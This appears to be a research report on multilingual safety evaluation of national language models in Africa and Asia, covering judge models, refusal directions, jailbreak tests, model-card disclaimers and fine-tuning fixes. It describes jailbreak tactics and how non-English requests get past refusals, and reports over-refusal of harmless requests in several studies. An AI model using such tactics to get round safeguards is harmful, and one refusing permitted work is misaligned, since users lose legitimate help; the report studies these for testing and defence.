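Tests built from native material can also miss harms that English-centered tools fail to detect. Ning and colleagues collected posts from forums and social media in the languages they tested, then used two safety models, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, to pick out the harmful ones. If neither model detected a local slur, the test could leave out posts containing it.

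Governments have so far worked mainly with translations. In November 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes ran a first joint test on Llama 3.1 405B. The test used existing benchmarks for mathematics, reading and general knowledge, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second round, which the network summarized in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes wrote about 6,000 new translated prompts in all.

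Vij and colleagues (2026) list Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu among the ten languages of the second round. The two models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum.

The Korean institute concluded from the second round that grading is partly subjective, translations are imperfect, and automatic grading has limits. It also described plans for a third round, from April to July, with more attention to choosing risks and designing tests. Candidate topics included multilingual and multicultural harms.

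### When the judge model fails

A judge model may refuse to grade material because of its own safety training. Azime and colleagues tried three judges on a sample of about 50 prompts per language. The table gives the percentage of judgments that failed or that the judge blocked, after up to three retries.

| Judge model | Harmful requests, English | Harmful requests, African languages | Harmless requests, English | Harmless requests, African languages |
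|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.85% | 70.83% | 3.43% | 10.81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.16% | 36.27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out the blocked judgments can badly distort a result. Suppose a model gives 40 harmful answers to 100 requests, and the judge blocks 36 judgments, 30 of them on harmful answers. The remaining 64 include only 10 harmful answers, so the compliance rate appears to be 16 percent when it is actually 40 percent. Gemini blocked seven times as many judgments in African languages as in English, so with Gemini as the judge, this error could be much larger in African languages.

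The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and had three people review its labels for each of three languages: Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. The reviewers agreed with between 87 percent (Yoruba) and 96 percent (Swahili) of the labels. They were confirming or rejecting the judge's labels, which makes high agreement easier to reach than if they had labeled the answers independently. The check did not cover Twi or Wolof, the two languages with the least web text.

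A judge that works well in English can also make more mistakes in another language. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, compared 2,024 panels of three judge models with human labels on English and Korean tests. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's "harmful" labels that are correct (precision) with the share of truly harmful items it finds (recall):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

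The panel that scored highest on the original English requests, at 0.882, scored 0.754 on Korean requests with Korean settings. The researchers chose a different panel, whose scores ranged from 0.783 to 0.864 across the versions of the requests.

Guard models cost less to run than commercial judges, but many work poorly in African languages. Azime and colleagues tested how well several of these models label requests as safe or unsafe, and nearly half had an F1 score of 53.1 percent or less. About half of the requests were harmful, so those scores are little better than guessing.

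The team also trained a refusal detector, a small model that uses a request and its answer to classify whether the answer is a refusal. It scored over 90 percent F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The existing detector had no training in African languages and could process only 512 tokens.

However, the high score may overstate how well the new detector recognizes refusals. In its training and test data, every harmful request was paired with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful answer, so a detector could score well by classifying only the request. It would then count compliance with a harmful request as a refusal, the worst mistake for a safety test. A fairer check would include harmful requests that models complied with and harmless ones they refused.

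### What the African tests found

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured models' activations instead of using judge models, which they considered too unreliable for the languages they studied. To build their dataset, LoDNA, they translated an English set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected each translation and then wrote a localized version.

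The researchers computed the refusal direction in English, r_en, and the same difference between harmful and harmless requests in each local language, r_local. They then measured how much of the English signal r_local retained:

retained share = 100 · ( r_local · r_en ) / ( r_en · r_en )

The dot between two lists of numbers means multiplying them position by position and adding the results. If r_en is (4, 0) and r_local is (0.3, 3), the retained share is 100 × 1.2/16, or 7.5 percent. In this example, the model still separates harmful from harmless requests in the local language, but almost entirely along a direction that plays no part in English refusals.

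These are the retained shares for translated requests at the sixteenth layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10 percent. Half of the values are negative, which means in those cases harmful requests lay slightly further from the English refusal region than harmless ones. Localizing the requests changed the values by at most about 3 points, so in these models the language mattered far more than the local setting.

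Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase. The average probability was 1.05 percent for translated requests and 1.15 percent for localized ones. These figures understate refusals, because a model can decline in other words or in another language. Garbled output can also lower them. But poor language skills don't explain every failure. In one case, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

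Other work on activations seems to contradict these results. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that refusal directions largely carry over between languages, although harmful and harmless requests separate most clearly in English. It covered widely used languages such as Chinese, German and Japanese, and also Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues could also rank harmful requests above harmless ones in most of the low-resource languages they tested.

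A small shift in the right direction can be enough to rank requests correctly but too small to trigger a refusal, which would reconcile the small positive values with this work. The negative values are harder to reconcile. The results may differ because Aziz and colleagues averaged their direction over ten languages, while Oppong and colleagues used only English. The models also break Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the activations.

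*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes the same pattern in behavior: models that refused requests in English complied in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, apparently because a refusal mechanism was present but did not activate. Oppong and colleagues note that developers do not explicitly train models of this size for safety in African languages. The models therefore probably never refused reliably in these languages, and a national project would have to add this behavior even if it preserved everything in the parent model.

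AfriGuard also compares finished answers. The judge gave each model two scores from 0 to 100, one for the quality of its language and one for how well it handled risk, which includes helping with harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
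| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna treats the languages almost equally, but the model that judges it belongs to the same family and may favor it. The small open models do much worse in African languages, partly because their answers are often unusable.

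The AfriqueQwen models are Qwen models adapted to African languages. If the 4-billion-parameter version was adapted from Qwen3.5 4B, as the names suggest, its risk score rose by 14.6 points in African languages and fell by 8 points in English. These changes would be consistent with the model becoming more fluent and losing some of its English refusals. The scores can't confirm this because they also count harmless requests, and the model's name doesn't specify which checkpoint it was adapted from.

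### English against regional languages in Asia

Singapore's safety testing exercise in late 2024 found more confirmed problems in regional languages than in English. IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence worked with nine partner institutes from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. They brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore. Another 308 people took part online.

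The exercise tested cultural bias in everyday use. The organizers told participants to behave like ordinary users, so the results don't measure refusals of harmful requests. The four models were AI Singapore's SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya 23-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each country's team tried three of them under code names. Participants flagged answers they considered biased, and annotators then accepted or rejected each flag.

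At the in-person event, annotators confirmed 408 of 829 flagged answers in English (49.2 percent) and 927 of 1,380 in the regional languages (67.2 percent). The difference was largest for prejudices specific to one country (44.3 percent in English and 77.3 percent in the regional languages) and smallest for race, religion and ethnicity (55.6 and 63.8 percent).

A difference of 18 points on this many answers is too large to be chance, but it may not come from the models. The percentages are shares of flagged answers, not of all answers. Participants may also have been better at spotting bias in their own languages, as IMDA acknowledges. IMDA-affiliated staff graded the answers in English, while an annotator from each country graded those in regional languages. If the national annotators recognized more local insults or applied a lower threshold, they would have confirmed more flags even if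 the models were equally biased in both.

These totals combine all four models, so they don't show whether SEA-LION did better than its competitors. Even separate scores would have been an uneven comparison, because the report lists the SEA-LION model as a "base" version, without the instruction training that the Llama model had.

LinguaSafe has 45,000 entries in 12 languages and tests both whether models recognize harmful content and how they respond to harmful requests. It gives results by model and language, and lower vulnerability scores are better. Ning and colleagues class Malay and Bengali as low-resource languages.

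| Model | English | Thai | Hungarian | Malay | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.70 | 38.68 | 34.28 | 33.02 | 47.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.64 | 20.63 | 26.69 | 21.57 | 23.41 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 26.71 | 37.48 | 35.70 | 30.73 | 37.72 |
| GPT-4o | 15.60 | 18.64 | 30.47 | 19.92 | 24.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.95 | 5.93 | 28.27 | 26.56 | 24.00 |

Gemma did best in English, but Qwen did worse in English than in the other four languages shown here. Llama was much weaker in Bengali and slightly stronger in Malay. The amount of text available in a language evidently doesn't determine a model's score. Some of the variation may come from the test itself, since the native material differs between languages.

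### When Korean is the safer language

ROK-FORTRESS provides the strongest evidence that a local language can lower harmful compliance. Researchers at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute wrote or adapted 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive security information. Most of the requests used jailbreak tactics, such as role-play or emotional appeals, to get past refusals. Professional translators translated the requests into Korean. For 670 requests, the team also varied the setting, for example by replacing an American military site with a Korean one. Each of these requests therefore had four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or a Korean setting.

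Judges checked each answer against a list of specific harms with weights from 1 to 3. If an answer contains harms with weights 1 and 2 from a list whose weights add up to 6, it scores 50 out of 100. A refusal scores 0.

On requests without a national setting, 12 of 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English. The average difference was about 10 points, and for Mistral Large 3 it was 28. A Korean setting lowered scores by another 4 points on average. Human graders found a difference in the same direction for all five models they checked, but it was statistically significant for only two.

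The Korean requests may simply have been weaker attacks. The team had refined its jailbreaks against American models, and translation can spoil wording that was tuned to work in English. To test this, the researchers removed the jailbreak tactics and asked for the same harmful things in one or two plain sentences. The average difference between the languages nearly disappeared, but the models split into groups:

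- Five closed commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points on average.
- Five open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points on average.
- Two Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2, complied less often in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points. Two others, K-EXAONE and Solar Open, showed almost no difference.

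Some models are also more cautious in Korean in general, refusing harmless requests more often than in English, in some cases roughly twice as often. But caution doesn't fully explain the difference. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean.

### What would reconcile the findings

The African and Korean results are compatible if the strength of a model's safeguards in a local language depends on its safety training in that language and on the kind of request. Korean has far more text online than Twi or Hausa, and the commercial models seem to refuse harmful requests in Korean reliably. The open models in the Korean study followed the African pattern when the requests were direct. Most national projects start from open models, so that result is more relevant to them, and a lower harm score on translated jailbreaks would falsely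 reassure them.

Jailbreaks written in Korean from the start would test whether translation weakened the attacks. If the open models comply with them as readily as with the English ones, it did. Lee and colleagues cite some evidence for this from another benchmark, CAGE, in which requests adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations. But CAGE used model-written requests and covered broader kinds of harm, so adaptation is not the only difference between the two studies.

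A comparison across languages would also need the same direct harmful requests in English, Korean and a language such as Twi, and harmless requests on the same subjects. Native speakers would have to distinguish refusals from unusable answers. If a lack of safety training is the main problem, compliance with harmful requests that the model understands should be highest in Twi. If general caution explains the Korean results, refusals of the harmless requests should rise as well. On the culture-specific requests in KSAFE-MM, a Korean benchmark that Lee and colleagues discuss, HyperCLOVA X had both the lowest attack success rate and the highest refusal rate, which points toward caution for at least one national model.

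## What small teams can do and who answers for the result

A project that wants to release a model that refuses harmful requests has seven jobs: listing the harms the model should not help with, writing training examples, collecting preference pairs, testing the model, attacking it to find weak points, monitoring its use after release, and repeating much of this for each new parent model. Several national projects have published how many people or how much computing time some of these jobs took, but cost figures are much harder to find.

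### The work and what it costs

The list of harms comes first because the training data and the tests both depend on it. NAVER wrote principles for its Korean model HyperCLOVA X that rule out categories of content such as advice on crime, according to *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024). Its staff then built safety datasets around those categories. After release, they kept watching for unforeseen risks and updated the categories when the model gained new features.

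The Japanese consortium LLM-jp found no Japanese dataset for training or testing safety, so its members and contracted annotators wrote questions by hand (*LLM-jp*, 2024). The first version, from April 2024, had 945 questions with reference answers. LLM-jp used 762 of them to fine-tune its second model and kept 183 for testing. A year later the set had grown to 1,800 pairs. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a Japanese model on the set made its answers safer without making its answers to ordinary questions less useful.

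If writing and checking one pair takes half an hour, which is only a guess, 1,800 pairs take 900 hours, or about five months of one person's working time. A small team can manage that if it can find people who write the language well and know the local risks. Suzuki and colleagues have translated the questions into English so that teams elsewhere can make their own versions.

The computing cost of safety training looks small next to the cost of adaptation. Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian family of models started by the technology company GoTo and the telecom operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, gives the clearest figures. For the 8-billion-parameter version, continued pretraining took 32 H100 chips five days, as the developers state on the card for GoTo's *Llama3 8B CPT Sahabat-AI v1*. Fine-tuning then took about 4 hours on 8 chips and a stage called alignment took 2 hours, according to GoTo's *Llama3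 8B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 Instruct*. In chip-hours:

- continued pretraining: 32 · 5 · 24 = 3,840
- fine-tuning: 8 · 4 = 32
- alignment: 8 · 2 = 16

The alignment stage used less than half a percent of the computing time of continued pretraining. It was not safety training, but a safety stage of similar size would need about as much computing time. The main expense is paying people to write the examples and judge the answers.

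Testing also requires people who speak the language. Azime and colleagues' African-language test has about 2,000 requests per language, and three native speakers labeled each one. At thirty seconds a label, those roughly 6,000 labels take about 50 hours of work per language, not including time to review a model's answers.

Attack testing, often called red teaming, multiplies the number of answers a team has to sort. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a Korean dataset of attacks and more than 30 attack techniques that the developers built for Mi:dm 2.0, a Korean and English model. One technique gives the model a harmful personality, and another adds demands about style to distract it from the harmful part of the request. A team that applied each of 30 techniques to 100 requests would have 3,000 answers to sort for every version of its model.

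| Job | Published example | People, time or computing |
|---|---|---|
| List of harms | Azime and colleagues | Advice from two policy experts, among other sources |
| Safety training data | LLM-jp | 1,800 handwritten pairs |
| Preference training | Sahabat-AI (general, not for safety) | 2 hours on 8 H100 chips |
| Tests | Azime and colleagues | Three native speakers for about 2,000 requests per language |
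| Attack testing | Mi:dm 2.0 | More than 30 techniques |
| Attack testing by the public | IMDA's exercise on cultural bias | 54 experts on site and 308 people online |
| Monitoring after release | HyperCLOVA X | No figure found |
| Repetition for a new parent model | SEA-LION, built on several model families | No figure found |

Projects that switch to the best open model each year have to repeat some of their safety work. Thian reports in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that by early 2026, AI Singapore had built versions of SEA-LION on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. Teams can reuse handwritten questions and answers when they change base models. Preference pairs carry over less well, because the rejected answers show the old model's mistakes and the new one may make different ones. Test results don't carry over at all, so teams have to test each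 new version again.

### SEA-LION's disclaimer

AI Singapore has released several generations of SEA-LION without doing the safety part of this work. It warns on the card for the first base model, *SEA-LION 7B*, that the model "has _not_ been aligned for safety" and that developers and users should do their own safety fine-tuning. The cards for the second generation's chat model, from August 2024, and for version 4.5, from May 2026, repeat this warning almost word for word.

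The warning accurately described the first model. AI Singapore had trained it from scratch on 980 billion tokens and released it as a pretrained checkpoint, so it had no trained refusals. The two later models follow instructions and were built from models that had already been post-trained. On both model cards, AI Singapore calls the model "commercial" and warns in the next sentence that nobody has aligned it for safety.

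A shortage of staff and chips only partly explains this. Training the first model took 22 days on 256 A100 chips, or about 135,000 chip-hours. Its model card lists 20 team members, and the card for version 4.5 lists 41, though some may not have worked full time. AI Singapore also ran every language evaluation of version 4.5 eight times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Those evaluations include recognizing toxic text but not refusing harmful requests. It already had a setup for repeated testing in seven regional languages, but to test refusals it still needed a set of harmful and harmless requests, and people or judge models to classify the answers.

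Before version 4.5 came out, AI Singapore released a guard model, SEA-Guard, which covers part of the gap. Mark Pereira, who heads partnerships for its AI products, told Thian in early 2026 that companies mostly tune their models for safety in English, so attackers ask for harmful things in other languages. He thinks SEA-LION is more resistant to this because it is fluent in the region's languages.

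There is little evidence for that claim. Aziz and colleagues' results showed that a model can understand a harmful request without refusing it, and fluency also makes harmful answers more usable. AI Singapore states on the model card for version 4.5, released a few months after the interview, that it did not test the model's robustness against adversarial prompts.

### From Llama 3 to Sahabat-AI

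Indonesia's Sahabat-AI shows what happens to this disclaimer when another team builds on the model. The 8-billion-parameter version is built on SEA-LION, which is built on Meta's Llama 3, according to the developers' own documents.

Meta did safety work on Llama 3, the model at the head of the chain. Meta (2024) describes red teaming by internal and external experts, fine-tuning on safe answers to risky prompts, and training on human ratings of which answers were better and safer. The company also trained Llama 3 to refuse fewer harmless requests than Llama 2 had. But it tuned the released models only for English output. More than 5 percent of the pretraining data was in over 30 other languages, so Llama 3 could read some Indonesian despite having had no safety training in it.

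AI Singapore started from the instruction-tuned version of that model. According to *Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B*, AI Singapore continued pretraining it on about 48 billion tokens of English, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, then trained it to follow instructions. GoTo took version 2.1 of the SEA-LION chat model, probably the August 2024 update, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, more than half of them Indonesian. GoTo then fine-tuned the model on about 771,000 instructions in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and English.

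| Model | Built from | Further training | Developer's statement on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Meta's post-training | Safety training and red teaming, with output tuned for English only |
| SEA-LION v2 chat model | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48 billion tokens, then instructions | "Not been aligned for safety" |
| Sahabat-AI v1 base model | SEA-LION v2.1 chat model | 50 billion tokens | "Not been aligned for safety" |
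| Sahabat-AI v1 chat model | Sahabat-AI v1 base model | 771,000 instructions, then 2 hours of alignment | "Not been aligned for safety" |

Only Meta claims to have done safety training, and its model then went through two rounds of continued pretraining to become the Indonesian model. By GoTo's account, the 2-hour alignment stage was not safety training.

Both projects started from instruction-tuned checkpoints, so this model began with English refusals that further training could weaken. It probably had few in Javanese or Sundanese to begin with. The published tests don't settle either point, because Azmi and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter Sahabat-AI, which is based on Gemma 2. The weights of all three chat models are public, so anyone could check by sending each model the same 500 requests in English, Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, for a total of 6,000 answers. A fall in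 English refusals from one model to the next would show which round of training weakened them. Low refusal rates in Javanese for all three would mean that the models had few refusals in that language from the start.

GoTo reports a change in the second generation of Sahabat-AI, which Featherless AI's *Sahabat-AI/Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT* (2025) dates to May 30, 2025. On a copy of the card for GoTo's *Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT*, the developers state that the 70-billion-parameter model "has been aligned for general safety topics", but they still advise users to do their own safety fine-tuning. The card names no safety dataset, describes no refusal tests and gives no results, so users cannot tell from it how much safety work is left. The model supports six languages, including Batak Toba and Balinese, and the statement does not specify which of them the safety training covered.

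### Projects that report safety work

Other national projects publish more than this. HyperCLOVA X's developers tested it on English and Korean safety benchmarks and had people evaluate its answers. The Mi:dm 2.0 team reports that the model strongly resisted the team's own attacks, but acknowledges that its handling of political and ethical questions needs improvement. *SeaLLMs* describes a test set that mixes safety questions with mathematics and everyday tasks in all the project's languages. Native speakers helped build the set, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers.

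LLM-jp graded its second model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5, on which 1 and 2 mean a safety violation and 3 means a safe answer that is unhelpful or has other serious faults. A model therefore can't earn a top score with safe but unhelpful answers. However, the scale would still give a curt refusal and some kinds of garbled text the same score.

The Swiss project Apertus publishes the broadest list of checks. Before releasing the new version, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, tested it by hand in nine areas:

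- weapons of mass destruction
- dual-use knowledge and insurgency
- influence operations
- sexual abuse, including of children
- cyberattacks
- instructions hidden in images or other inputs
- disinformation
- health advice
- defamation of private people

The project measured over-refusal and performance on safety benchmarks, and it published the charter of principles that guided parts of the model's alignment training. Because it trained its first generation from scratch, it had to do safety work that other teams inherit from a parent model. It also had a core team of 23 people, more than 90 other contributors and a national supercomputer, which few projects in this field could match.

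| Model | Safety data or training | Languages of the safety tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | Own safety datasets | English, Korean | Lee and colleagues |
| Mi:dm 2.0 | Own Korean attack dataset | Korean | None found |
| LLM-jp | 1,800 handwritten pairs | Japanese | None found |
| Apertus 1.5 | Training guided by a published charter | About 60 languages | Discussed by Xu and colleagues |
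| Typhoon 2 | Safety examples, some of them later reused in a Thai test | Thai | Ukarapol and colleagues, some with ties to the developer |
| Sahabat-AI v2 70B | "General safety topics", no dataset named | None named | None found |
| SEA-LION v4.5 | None by AI Singapore | None | None found |

Testers and developers are often the same people. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, who measured Apertus's refusals in about 60 languages, all belong to the Apertus team. AnswerCarefully compared 12 Japanese models, and two of its researchers also worked on the latest LLM-jp model. This doesn't make their results wrong, and Neuwinger and colleagues did report a clear rise in over-refusal in the newer Apertus, which reflects badly on their own project. But when developers test their own models, outsiders depend on them to choose the test requests and to publish bad results.

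### Whether safety belongs to the deployer

AI Singapore's disclaimer rests on an argument that many developers of open models share. They reason that a model has many uses and should behave differently in a school than in a police archive, and that only the organization that puts the model into service (the deployer) knows its users, its sector's rules and its country's law. Meta argues that only the model's provider can put some protections in place, while others work only when an application's developer adds them.

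Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) adds that stricter models refuse more harmless requests. A filter that blocks every question about scams will also block questions from people who want to protect themselves from identity theft. The guide lets application developers decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, since the right balance depends on the audience.

A Singaporean agency has shown that a capable deployer can do safety training itself. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training SEA-LION's version 2.1 chat model to be less toxic in Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore. Five of the six researchers worked for GovTech, the government's technology agency. They started from the same SEA-LION release that GoTo used for Sahabat-AI, whose safety training GoTo left to its users. GovTech's work would not have filled that gap,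 because it dealt with toxic language in Singlish, not harmful requests in Indonesian.

Most deployers don't have GovTech's expertise. A clinic or small company that installs Sahabat-AI has no engineers who train language models, yet under the disclaimer it is expected to do the safety training that AI Singapore and GoTo did not do. Responsibility also didn't really pass to an independent Indonesian team when Sahabat-AI was developed, since 28 of the 38 developers named on the first chat model's card worked for AI Singapore and the other 10 for GoTo.

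Leaving the work to deployers also duplicates it. The page for AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B-IT* (2024) lists 228 adapters (small sets of added weights, such as those LoRA produces) and 10 fine-tuned models built on it. If each of those teams followed the advice on the card, they would write much the same refusals more than 200 times, when AI Singapore could have written them once. Later fine-tuning would have removed some of those refusals, so the teams would still have needed to test their models, but testing for lost refusals takes less skill than adding refusals from scratch.

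Companies that host the models don't take on the safety work either. NVIDIA offers several of them through its service, but it labels an early SEA-LION chat model as a demonstration that is not for production and says it neither owns nor developed the model. NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* reprints the developers' safety disclaimer for a Sahabat-AI model.

There is a strong case for making the deployer responsible for decisions that depend on use, such as whether a model may discuss medication doses or election candidates. But hardly any deployer wants a model to explain how to make explosives or defraud pensioners. The developer of the national model is better placed to handle those requests in the local language, because it has the native speakers, the chips and the training data. If it can't, it can at least publish refusal rates and the share of unusable answers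 for each language. A deployer who reads only that a model "has not been aligned for safety" can't tell whether it refuses 10 percent or 90 percent of harmful requests.

### What licenses and law ask of someone who adapts a model

Meta makes developers responsible for safety in the languages they add to its Llama models. Under the Llama 3 model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3 8B* page, use in languages other than English is out of scope, but developers may fine-tune the model for other languages if they comply with the license. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages. Meta states more explicitly in its guide that it has not tuned this model for safety in any others, and that developers who add a language are responsible for safe use in it.

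Meta makes the team that adds Indonesian responsible for safety, and that team's disclaimer passes the responsibility to users, which leaves nobody in charge. Meta's guide is meant for teams like this one. In it, Meta describes how to prepare safety data, train on it and attack the resulting model, but only recommends these steps and doesn't ask for test results that would show whether an adapted model is safe in the new language.

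Teams that publish under a standard open-source license attach even fewer conditions. AI Singapore released both its first model and version 4.5 under the MIT license and disclaims liability for any damage. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) defend this approach for the latest Japanese model. They doubt that license restrictions stop misuse, since people who mean harm can ignore them. Careful users have to work out whether vague prohibitions cover their project, and some may drop useful work. The team therefore uses the Apache 2.0 license without added restrictions, but still considers users responsible for checking that the model suits their purpose and for verifying its answers.

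The argument is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but it doesn't cover deployers who mean well and don't know that the model lacks refusals. Apertus addresses that case with little effort. Its models carry the same Apache 2.0 license, but anyone who downloads them has to accept an acceptable-use policy first. The project can then send deployers updates, such as a warning that a release complies with a certain kind of request in Romansh.

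Licenses also affect how a small team gets its safety data. The quickest way to produce thousands of refusals is to have a strong commercial model write them. Liu and colleagues don't use GPT, Claude or Llama models to create training data, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their services to develop competing models, and Meta attaches naming and other conditions to models trained on Llama's output. They also reject public datasets made with such models. A team that follows this rule has to write its refusals by hand or generate them with a model under an open-source license, such as Qwen3-32B, which LLM-jp used to rate web pages.

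Governments have begun to legislate on AI, and in Southeast Asia they have so far focused mainly on control. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that emphasizes sovereignty over data, infrastructure and models, according to Fulcrum. A country can fully control a model that complies with every harmful request, so this kind of sovereignty does not replace testing.

The same governments have acted against a foreign developer. When xAI's Grok let users create sexualized images of women and children without consent, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned it within weeks and lifted the bans only after xAI restricted the feature. A ban is harder to impose on a domestic model. Sahabat-AI's developers are working with the Indonesian government on a platform for public services, which would make the state a major customer. But a customer of that size can demand test results before it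 signs a contract, without a new law.

### The Malaysian proposals

Malaysia had a public debate about this when its first national models appeared. In August 2025 the conglomerate YTL launched ILMU, and the company Zetrix AI offered NurAI, a model meant to give guidance in line with Islamic law. Chan Tzu Kit, an adviser on AI risks, welcomed both in an interview with The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, and argued that trust in them would depend on safety and governance. He proposed that:

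- both developers publish model cards
- independent evaluators test the models in Malay, including how often they refuse and how accurate they are on religion, health and finance
- local testers attack the models, with rewards for those who find jailbreaks or data leaks
- people review answers to sensitive questions, and the models draw on authenticated sources
- the country set up a single portal for reporting incidents, with independent audits every year

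Chan wanted the National AI Office to make the two models early pilots for national and regional safeguards.

Publishing refusal rates in Malay would already be more than AI Singapore does for SEA-LION. The tests would also need harmless requests, since a model that gives religious guidance may avoid every delicate question. YTL built ILMU from scratch, so evaluators have no parent model to compare it with and would have to use other models that work in Malay, such as SEA-LION.

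Chan estimated that Malaysia could start one part of his plan, an institute for research on AI safety and economic change, with RM1 million a year. That budget would also have to cover his other concerns, including job losses and the threat that synthetic substitutes pose to palm oil exports, so only some of it could go to testing language models.

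## Low-cost ways to restore or add refusals

A project with only a few engineers can repair weak refusals. It can fine-tune the model on refusals in the local language, train it on comparisons between better and worse answers, or adjust its weights by adding and subtracting those of related models. It can also leave the model unchanged and use a guard model to screen its inputs and outputs. These methods differ in cost and in whether they can add refusals that the model never had.

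### Safety examples in the local language

The simplest fix is another round of supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Azmi and colleagues tried this on Sailor2 8B, the model that gave the most unsafe answers in their Indonesian test. They used GPT-4o to write a safe answer to each of the 2,014 formal Indonesian requests outside the set of 500, then trained Sailor2 on the pairs for one epoch with LoRA.

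| Variety (500 requests each) | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 (40.2%) | 35 (7.0%) |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 (32.8%) | 29 (5.8%) |
| Javanese | 196 (39.2%) | 45 (9.0%) |
| Sundanese | 178 (35.6%) | 45 (9.0%) |

All the training examples were in formal Indonesian, yet the model improved almost as much in Javanese and Sundanese. Its improvement varied more by topic. Across the four varieties, unsafe answers to requests for help with crime and other malicious uses fell from 142 to 7, while those that spread misinformation fell only from 126 to 61. Refusal examples can teach a model to decline a type of request, but they don't give it the facts it needs to avoid false statements.

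The test may overstate the improvement because variations of the same request could appear in both the training and test sets. Azmi and colleagues wrote 321 requests about Indonesian matters by hand, used the open model QwQ-32B to expand them to 1,042, and only then split them into the two sets. GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results.

Scores on six Indonesian benchmarks changed by less than one point each, so the training had little effect on the model's general ability. However, Azmi and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and their training set had no harmless requests to discourage it.

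Lemofouet and colleagues measured this in Hausa and found that it can be a serious problem. They used Google Translate to translate 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, restoring harmful meaning that the software had softened and replacing Western organizations with local ones. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then applied DPO to both.

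| Version | False refusals of harmless prompts | Helpfulness (0 to 1) | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

All five versions had a perfect refusal rate, so only the other measures distinguish them. The mismatch between helpfulness and false refusals affects every row, so small differences in helpfulness mean little.

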